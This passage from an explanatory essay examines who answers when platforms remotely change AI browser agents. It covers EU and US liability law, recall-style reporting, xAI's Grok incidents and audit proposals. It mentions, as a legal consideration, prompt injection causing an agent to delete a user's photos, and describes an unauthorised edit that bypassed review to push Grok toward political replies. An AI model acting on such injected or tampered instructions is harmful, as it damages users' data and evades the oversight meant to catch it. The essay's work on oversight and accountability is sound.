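Criminals can also look up their own sites and clean one up just long enough to pass a review. If a site repeatedly returns to harmful behaviour, Google can refuse new review requests from it for 30 days. Google has evidently decided that helping the owners of hacked and misclassified sites is worth giving criminals some information.

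Agent platforms could copy most of this. A lookup page would have spared the publisher weeks of testing, and platforms could deal with owners who aren't their customers by having them prove they control the domain. OpenAI would also have to shorten how long its software saves a block. Otherwise, a site that wins its appeal could stay blocked for some users for another day.

Reviews would be harder for blocks unrelated to malware. An owner can remove malicious code and ask Google to look again, but can't repair a site that a platform avoids for "compliance" reasons. To appeal, the owner would at least need to know which law or policy the block was based on, and whether someone who wasn't involved in imposing it would consider the appeal.

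## Who is answerable when a remote change causes harm?

A successful appeal can get a website unblocked, but it doesn't compensate anyone for harm a change has already done. Anthropic tells people who use Claude in Chrome that they "remain responsible for all browser actions" it takes on their behalf. Anthropic's help page says this includes purchases, published messages, changes to data and compliance with each website's terms, including any ban on automated access. Yet Anthropic can change the agent's behavior overnight, and users may not find out until something goes wrong.

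Users should answer for much of what they ask an agent to do. Someone who tells it to buy a non-refundable ticket, for example, should pay for the ticket. Holding users responsible is harder to justify when they make the same request as last week and only the platform's software has changed.

### A booking made twice

Suppose a platform updates its agent to click a button again if a page doesn't respond within five seconds. This makes the agent faster on most websites. The next morning, a user in Germany asks the agent to book a non-refundable hotel room for €400. The travel site takes eight seconds to confirm, so the agent submits the form twice and the site charges the user €800.

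| Party | What it could claim | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| User | A refund from the travel site, or compensation from the platform | The site's terms, and the platform's statement that users are responsible |
| Administrator's company, if it paid for the room | Compensation from the platform | Its business contract may limit the platform's liability, and consumer law doesn't protect it |
| Travel site | The cost of handling the duplicate, from the user or the platform | It usually has no contract with the platform, and its own form accepted the duplicate |
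| Platform | That the user, the administrator or the site was partly at fault | It made the change that caused the problem |

The platform's arguments have some merit. Many websites attach a one-time code to each form and ignore a second copy, and this one didn't. An administrator might also have let the agent submit forms on the site without asking. But neither the site nor the administrator had any warning that the agent would start clicking twice.

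The user would probably ask the travel site for a refund first. EU shoppers can usually cancel an online purchase within 14 days, but hotel rooms for particular dates are an exception. The user could also dispute the payment with their card company, which might decide that the user had authorised the agent to pay. If both refuse, the user would have to seek compensation from the platform. The appeals court in Amazon v. Perplexity called the agent the user's tool, but it was deciding who had accessed Amazon's computers, not who is liable when the tool is faulty.

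### What EU contract law offers the user

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/770* (2019), known as the Digital Content Directive, covers digital services that consumers pay for, and many that they receive in exchange for personal data. The service must match the contract and do what customers can reasonably expect. An agent that books two rooms when the user asked for one presumably fails that standard.

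Article 19 of the directive adds conditions for changes that go beyond keeping the service up to standard. The contract must allow the change and give a valid reason for it, consumers must not pay extra, and the platform must explain the change clearly. If the change makes the service more than slightly worse, the platform must also tell consumers reasonably in advance, in a form they can keep, such as an email. They can then end the contract free of charge within 30 days of the notice or the change, whichever is later. If the platform sent a notice on 1 March about a change on 20 March, consumers would have until 19 April.

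Users don't have this right to leave if the platform lets them keep the old version at no extra cost and that version still meets the standard. For a cloud agent, this could mean running the old checkpoint for some users. Keeping the old version wouldn't work for a security fix, because it would still have the weakness.

Article 19 suits deliberate changes, such as blocking an agent from opening bank websites after people had paid to use it on them. It does little about the double booking, because the platform thought its update was an improvement and so had no reason to warn anyone that the service would get worse.

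The user's better argument is that the faulty agent doesn't meet the standard in the contract. The directive would then entitle them to a repair and, if that failed, to a partial refund or an end to the contract. But a partial refund of a €20 subscription wouldn't cover a €400 hotel room. The directive leaves compensation for such losses to national law, according to *Digital content and services*, a guide from the consumer advice centre ECC Finland. German law presumes that a company that breaks a contract was at fault, so the platform would have to show that it had taken proper care, for example by testing the update on slow pages.

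### The new rules on defective products

From 9 December 2026, a stricter law, the European Union's Product Liability Directive (*Directive (EU) 2024/2853*, 2024), covers software that causes certain kinds of damage. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

Manufacturers could previously escape liability by showing that a defect had probably arisen after the product went on sale. They lose this defence if the defect comes from an update within their control, or from the lack of an update needed for safety. The directive treats a product as within its manufacturer's control for as long as the manufacturer can supply updates. A platform therefore couldn't escape liability for such a defect by showing that the agent worked properly when the user first signed up.

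According to the recitals, or explanatory paragraphs, of the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), software counts as a product even when people use it through the cloud, and warnings can't make a defective product safe. The directive itself prevents a company from using a contract to exclude its liability to an injured person. Anthropic's statement that users are responsible would therefore not defeat a valid claim, although a court could reduce the compensation if the user's carelessness had contributed to the damage.

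Even so, the user with two hotel rooms would probably get nothing under this law. It covers death, injury, damage to property and the loss of personal data files, but not a purely financial loss.

The same update could cause damage that the directive does cover. Suppose a user asks the agent to delete one old album from an online photo collection. The site responds slowly, so the agent clicks again. By then the list has moved up, and the second click deletes an album of family photographs. The user could claim the cost of recovering them, unless they had a backup and lost nothing. If the user also used the photographs for work, the directive wouldn't cover the lost files. If the agent had sent the album to a stranger instead, the user would have to rely on data protection law, because the directive doesn't cover privacy breaches by themselves.

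The user would still need evidence, most of which the platform holds. Once a claim is plausible, a court can order the platform to disclose relevant records. If the platform doesn't comply, the court must presume that the agent was defective unless the platform proves otherwise. If technical complexity makes the case excessively difficult to prove, the user only has to show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. The user doesn't have to explain how the AI works internally.

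Germany also lets courts order third parties to disclose evidence, according to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026). A court could order the photo site to disclose its record of the two clicks. The site could withhold trade secrets, and its refusal to disclose evidence wouldn't create a presumption against the platform.

If a prompt injection had caused the deletion and the agent was less safe than the public is entitled to expect, the platform couldn't reduce its liability by blaming the attacker. It could escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. That would be difficult for prompt injection in general, which has been well known for years, but might be possible for an entirely new technique. Finland doesn't allow this defence, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

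### Old agents and late countries

EU countries have until 9 December to write the directive into national law, and many will be late. In late summer 2026, Reed Smith counted three countries that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve with draft laws and twelve further behind. Germany published its law on 27 October. Ireland, where several platforms have their European headquarters, had published no draft by 4 December, but its government said it would meet the deadline, according to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). People generally can't sue a company directly under an EU directive, so those in countries that miss the deadline may have to wait for a national law.

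The new rules apply to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026, so the old rules initially cover Claude in Chrome, which was released earlier. A later update can bring an older product under the new rules if the update counts as a substantial modification, as Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) notes.

Unless product safety law sets a different threshold, an update is substantial if it meets two conditions. It must change the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer didn't foresee in its first risk assessment. It must also create a new hazard, change the nature of an existing one or increase the risk. Letting an agent spend money when it could previously only read websites would probably qualify, but adding a five-second retry probably wouldn't. A platform might try to avoid the new rules by writing a first risk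 assessment so broad that it covers almost any update, and courts will have to decide whether to accept that.

The United Kingdom may follow the EU. In October 2026 its Law Commission proposed treating software and AI as products, but its final report isn't due until late 2027, according to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026).

The EU had also planned an AI Liability Directive to help people sue AI companies that had been at fault, but the Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 (Micallef Grimaud, 2026, *The EU's Approach To AI Liability*). Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung wrote in April 2026 that no jurisdiction has a liability framework for autonomous agents (*AI Identity*). This is fair if it means a law written for agents, but general contract and product law already gives some users a claim. The worst gap is for ordinary financial losses, the kind a shopping agent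 is most likely to cause.

### What regulators can see

The EU's AI Act is meant to prevent harm and doesn't compensate victims. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) says the Act gives individuals no right to sue, though they can complain to a national authority.

The act's main duties on oversight and incidents apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those that choose job applicants or assess people for loans. The company that supplies such a system must design it so that people can understand, override and stop it. The company must also monitor the system after release and report serious incidents. An organisation that uses the system must monitor it too, and suspend its use if the system threatens people's health, safety or rights.

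In June 2026 the EU postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of how people use them, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. A general-purpose agent that books hotels is probably not high-risk, so the duties wouldn't apply to the double booking even after they take effect.

Gardhouse and colleagues find that suppliers of high-risk systems must build in oversight measures or tell their customers which ones to use, but the customers have no clear duty to put those measures in place. Stopping an agent may also come too late. Restoring the old version of the booking agent would prevent further duplicate bookings but wouldn't cancel the rooms already booked.

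Some of the act already applies to the models inside agents. The European Commission has been able to fine the makers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, as The Next Web reported that month. The makers of the most advanced models must also assess "systemic" risks, such as losing control of a model, and report serious incidents, though a batch of duplicate hotel bookings is unlikely to count as one.

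Gardhouse and colleagues argue that regulators can see little of what happens to agents after release, because companies report mainly before a product reaches the market. A report may be out of date a month later if the platform has given the agent a new tool or wider permissions. Regulators can demand documents and sometimes source code, but they need to know when to ask. Staffing makes this harder. The EU's AI Office had about 125 staff in late 2025, and only two of its six units dealt with enforcing the rules on agents. METR, a private organisation that mainly tests what advanced models can do as agents, had 30 staff for that narrower job.

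Responsibility is also spread across several companies. One may supply the model, another the agent and a third a tool the agent uses. The act barely covers companies that only make tools. This problem is smaller for the main browser agents, because companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI make both the model and the agent. These companies have most of the relevant information, but regulators lack a routine way to get it.

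Gardhouse and colleagues want regulators to have ongoing information about how agents behave in practice. A live feed from people's browsers would seriously invade their privacy. Regular reports on the platform's own changes, including the number of faults and reversals, would avoid that and probably be more useful for finding a bad update.

### Does the Digital Services Act require reasons for a block?

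Article 17 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires companies that store users' content to explain certain restrictions. For example, a social network that removes someone's post or suspends their account for breaking its rules must generally give that person a statement of reasons.

This duty probably doesn't apply to an agent's domain list. A newspaper publishes articles on its own website, and OpenAI doesn't store them for the newspaper as a social network stores a post. When an agent refuses to open the site, OpenAI is restricting what its agent does, not removing something the newspaper or the user uploaded.

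The act may protect a user suspended for alleged misuse but not a publisher whose site the platform blocks by mistake. An agent service that stores the user's files and conversations may count as a hosting service, and the platform may then have to explain why it closed the account.

### What US law leaves out

An American user's claim would begin with the platform's terms. OpenAI's terms of December 2024, for example, limited its liability to the greater of $100 or what the user had paid for the service in the previous 12 months. Someone on a $20 monthly plan could recover at most $240, which wouldn't cover a $400 room.

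The travel site could argue that the second booking is a valid contract. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which 49 states have adopted, automated systems can form a contract even if no person reviewed what they did. The act also lets people undo some mistakes they make when dealing with another party's automated system, such as ordering 11 rooms instead of one. It is unclear whether this rule covers a mistake by the user's own agent.

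Product liability law is unlikely to help someone with an extra hotel room. It is mostly state law, and most states don't allow product claims for purely financial losses. Courts also disagree about whether software is a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product claims against the chatbot company Character.AI over a teenager's death, but only where they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas in its conversations. That decision may help people whom an agent physically harms.

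California and New York require large AI developers to report critical safety incidents to the state. California's law took effect in January 2026 and generally gives developers 15 days to report. New York's starts on 1 January 2027 and gives them 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Gardhouse and colleagues note that these laws base their stricter duties on who developed the AI, not on what a system is for. This avoids arguments about whether booking travel is high-risk, but it leaves out capable agents from smaller companies.

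The laws also leave out most of the harm that browser agents are likely to cause. California's definition of a critical incident includes a loss of control that injures or kills someone, and harm from a "catastrophic" risk. Such a risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from certain listed dangers. It would take 2.5 million duplicate bookings at $400 each to cause that much damage, and a faulty retry isn't one of the listed dangers. New York's threshold is similarly high. Neither law requires the platform to refund users or to tell website owners about a change to its domain list.

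### Does the power to patch create a duty to patch?

Suppose a platform learns on Monday that its agent is making duplicate bookings but doesn't fix the problem until Friday. Whether the platform is to blame for the duplicates made in between depends partly on whether it had a duty to act.

EU law comes close to creating a duty to provide updates. The recitals to the Product Liability Directive state that it imposes no such duty, but a manufacturer is liable if the lack of a safety update makes its product defective and causes damage that the directive covers. A company with a conventional program can sometimes blame the customer for not installing the update. The provider of a cloud agent can hardly ever do so, because the platform installs the update itself. Article 8 of the Digital Content Directive goes further and requires the supplier of a continuing service to provide the updates,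 including security updates, that keep the service up to standard for as long as the contract lasts.

The best argument for a wider duty is that only the platform can make the repair. The owner of a faulty car can take it to an independent garage, but the user of a faulty agent can't retrain a model on the platform's servers. The platform is also likely to discover the fault first, because it can see hundreds of complaints while each user sees only one strange booking.

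American courts sometimes judge negligence with a formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing*, a case from 1947. A party is negligent if it fails to take a precaution when

B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it and L is the size of the loss. Suppose the agent makes a million bookings a day, duplicates one in 10,000 and causes a loss of $400 each time. The expected loss is 1,000,000 × 0.0001 × $400, or $40,000 a day. If a tested fix costs $60,000, the harm it prevents will exceed its cost within two days. Turning off the automatic retry would cost much less, and the platform could do it on Monday afternoon.

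The main argument against a duty to fix agents already in use is that it could push platforms to release fixes before testing them properly, and a hasty fix may do more harm than the original fault. A duty based on the ability to send updates might also encourage companies to give up that ability, or to close a product instead of supporting it. It would apply to a company that can repair its agents remotely, but not to one that releases an open-weight model and leaves users to find their own fixes.

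Another objection to a broad duty to patch is that users may not want the update. Someone who relies on an agent to fill in a particular form may prefer its present behaviour, even with its faults, and the duty would give platforms an excuse to override that preference. Some problems, such as prompt injection, also have no complete fix, so platforms could not obey a law that required them to eliminate those problems.

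These are good reasons not to require an immediate patch for every fault, but they don't justify doing nothing. A duty to respond reasonably would let the platform switch off the faulty function, warn users or temporarily block a site while it tested a lasting repair. Users could still refuse changes that affect only themselves. Under the Product Liability Directive, a better version doesn't by itself prove that the earlier one was defective, which addresses the worry a platform might have that issuing a fix would amount to admitting fault.

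### How car makers report remote fixes

American car makers already have a duty to act on safety defects in cars they have sold. They must report a defect to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) within five working days of finding it, notify the owners and fix the cars for free. The same rules apply when the maker can fix the defect with a remote software update, which NHTSA still calls a recall.

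In September 2021, Tesla sent its cars an update that helped them detect the flashing lights of emergency vehicles. At the time, NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, was investigating crashes in which Teslas had hit parked emergency vehicles. Tesla didn't file a recall, and in October the agency wrote to ask why. It stated in the letter that a manufacturer must file a recall notice if a remote update deals with a safety defect.

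Later that month, a Tesla update caused some of the cars that received it on 23 October to give false collision warnings or brake unexpectedly. Tesla removed the update or disabled the affected functions within hours, and sent out a corrected version two days later. It then filed a recall for 11,704 cars, although all but 17 had the corrected software by 29 October.

The recall did little to speed up the repair, but it created a public record of the fault, the number of cars affected, and when Tesla learned of the fault and responded. Someone whose car had braked unexpectedly on 23 October could use that record to show that the car was probably at fault, whereas the user with two hotel rooms has no similar record to use.

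Recall filings also make it easier for a regulator to check whether a fix worked. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars to strengthen Autopilot's checks that drivers were paying attention. The following April, after more crashes, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix was adequate. It noted that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it.

A similar system for agents would need a different threshold, because agents mostly put money, data and privacy at risk, not lives. The law might require a report when a fault has cost users more than a set amount in total or affected more than a set number of accounts. The report could give the dates, the fix, the number of people affected and whether the platform had repaid them. Platforms should be able to delay publication if the details would help attackers.

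Agents also change far more often than cars do. If a platform had to file a public notice every time it reworded an instruction, people would miss the important ones. Most changes belong in an internal record that regulators, courts and auditors can consult.

### Who can push a change?

On 14 May 2025, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions on the social network X. xAI said the next day that someone had made an unauthorised edit to Grok's instructions at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, directing it to give a particular response on a political topic. The company said the edit broke its policies and bypassed its normal review process. It didn't name the person responsible.

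xAI promised to publish Grok's instructions, add checks so that employees couldn't change them without review, and have staff monitor its answers around the clock. The need for new checks suggests that the old review process depended too much on employees choosing to follow it. A stronger system would refuse to load any instructions that a second person hadn't approved.

The review process has to cover everything that can change an agent's behaviour, including monitors, domain lists and the software that assembles the model's input, as well as the instructions themselves. In July 2025, Grok posted antisemitic messages after an update. xAI blamed a change to code that supplied the bot with instructions, and said the change had been active for 16 hours.

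An unauthorised edit to a browser agent could take longer to notice than the edit to Grok, because Grok's strange replies appeared in public, where thousands of people could compare them. If someone made a browser agent avoid one newspaper or prefer one shop, each user would see only an ordinary refusal or purchase.

The right amount of review depends on the change. If a website is stealing passwords, one employee should be able to block it immediately, and a colleague should check the decision within a day. A change to how the agent handles payments can wait for approval. A block that serves the platform's legal or commercial interests also needs a reviewer from outside the team that asked for it.

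### A record of each change

A useful record would let someone work out what had changed without having to ask everyone involved. For the double booking, it might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Change | Click again if a page doesn't respond within five seconds |
| Reason | Users complained that tasks were stalling |
| Sites | All |
| Author and approver | An engineer on the browser team, and a reviewer from the payments team |
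| Test result | The agent finished 96% of 500 test tasks, up from 91%. No test page took longer than five seconds to confirm a payment. |
| Version and release | Instruction version 212, sent to 5% of users on 1 June and everyone on 3 June |
| Expiry date | 1 September, unless a reviewer renews it |

The "test result" entry shows how the fault got through. The agent did better overall, but nobody had tested it on slow payment pages, where a second click would be dangerous. If the approver had read that entry carefully, they might have limited the retry to pages without a payment form. After the first complaints, the release dates would help staff connect the duplicates with the change.

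An expiry date is especially useful for emergency measures, because a platform may block a website in a hurry and then forget about it. This may have happened to the publisher whose sites OpenAI's agents wouldn't open. The date should trigger a new check rather than end the block automatically, since the site could still be dangerous. If a block followed a lawsuit or a business deal, the "reason" field would make it harder for the platform to claim later that it had acted for users' safety.

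Writing these records takes time, and they could become evidence against the platform. But under the new EU rules, a court may presume that a platform's agent was defective if the platform can't produce relevant evidence. Good records could also show that a fault came from the website or the user.

### Signed receipts for an agent's actions

The change record describes the software, but the user also needs evidence of what the agent did. Kaul, Lan and Gupta (2026), two of whom work at eBay, propose a system called AgentBound in *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents*. The system checks every important action and produces a signed receipt for it.

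AgentBound compares each proposed action with three sets of rules. The first covers what the user has authorised the agent to do, such as spend up to a set amount. The second, which the researchers call a constitution, contains the owner's rules for how the agent should behave, such as asking before it publishes anything. The third describes what the action does on the website and whether the user can reverse it. Each set produces a decision to permit, review or deny the action, and the strictest decision applies.

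The receipt records the action, the three decisions, the final result and the exact versions of the rules. The agent signs it with a cryptographic key, and then AgentBound signs both the receipt and the agent's signature. Anyone with the public keys and the old rules can later rerun the check and detect whether someone has altered the receipt.

Two such receipts would be good evidence that the agent submitted the hotel form twice. But running the check again might only confirm that both bookings were within the user's spending limit. To catch the duplicate, the check would need a rule for counting bookings or detecting a repeated one.

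The receipt also wouldn't show why the agent had clicked again. Kaul and colleagues describe fields for the versions of the rules, but not for the versions of the model or the platform's general instructions. If receipts included those two version numbers, an investigator could match each receipt to the platform's change record and find out whether the duplicates began with the update.

A signature shows that nobody has changed the receipt since the key's owner signed it, but not that the receipt was accurate. AgentBound's guarantees also hold only if every action passes through the system and nobody has compromised the system or its keys. If the platform runs the system, the user still has to trust the platform, unless someone independent keeps a copy of the receipts. AgentBound isn't designed to stop prompt injection. Its developers have designed a benchmark but haven't published results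 yet.

### Outside audits

An outside auditor could check whether a platform follows its own procedures, which is easier if the safeguards are separate from the agent. Kaptein and colleagues argue that nobody can audit or update guardrails independently if they are part of the agent's own program. An auditor can examine a separate domain list or action monitor without understanding the whole model.

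The auditor also has to know that the version they tested is the one people use. Companies often publish model cards, which describe a model's training and test results. Otsuka and colleagues point out that these cards contain no cryptographic proof that the running model matches the description. An agent's instructions can also change after the test. A platform could record a hash of each version, which is a short code calculated from the file. Any edit to the file changes the hash. An auditor with access to the servers could then check that the running version has the same hash as the approved one.

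Auditors could check a random sample of change records instead of reading every one. If 1% of changes had gone out without approval, a sample of 300 would include at least one of them about 95% of the time. But sampling finds only recorded changes, and an edit like the one to Grok, which got around the review process, might leave no record.

The auditor should start by comparing the instructions, domain list and checkpoint in use with those from the previous audit, and ask who approved each difference. They could also count how many sites the platform had blocked for security, legal or commercial reasons and publish the totals without naming the sites. The auditor should have to answer to a regulator, because a platform that chooses and pays its own auditor could pick a lenient one.
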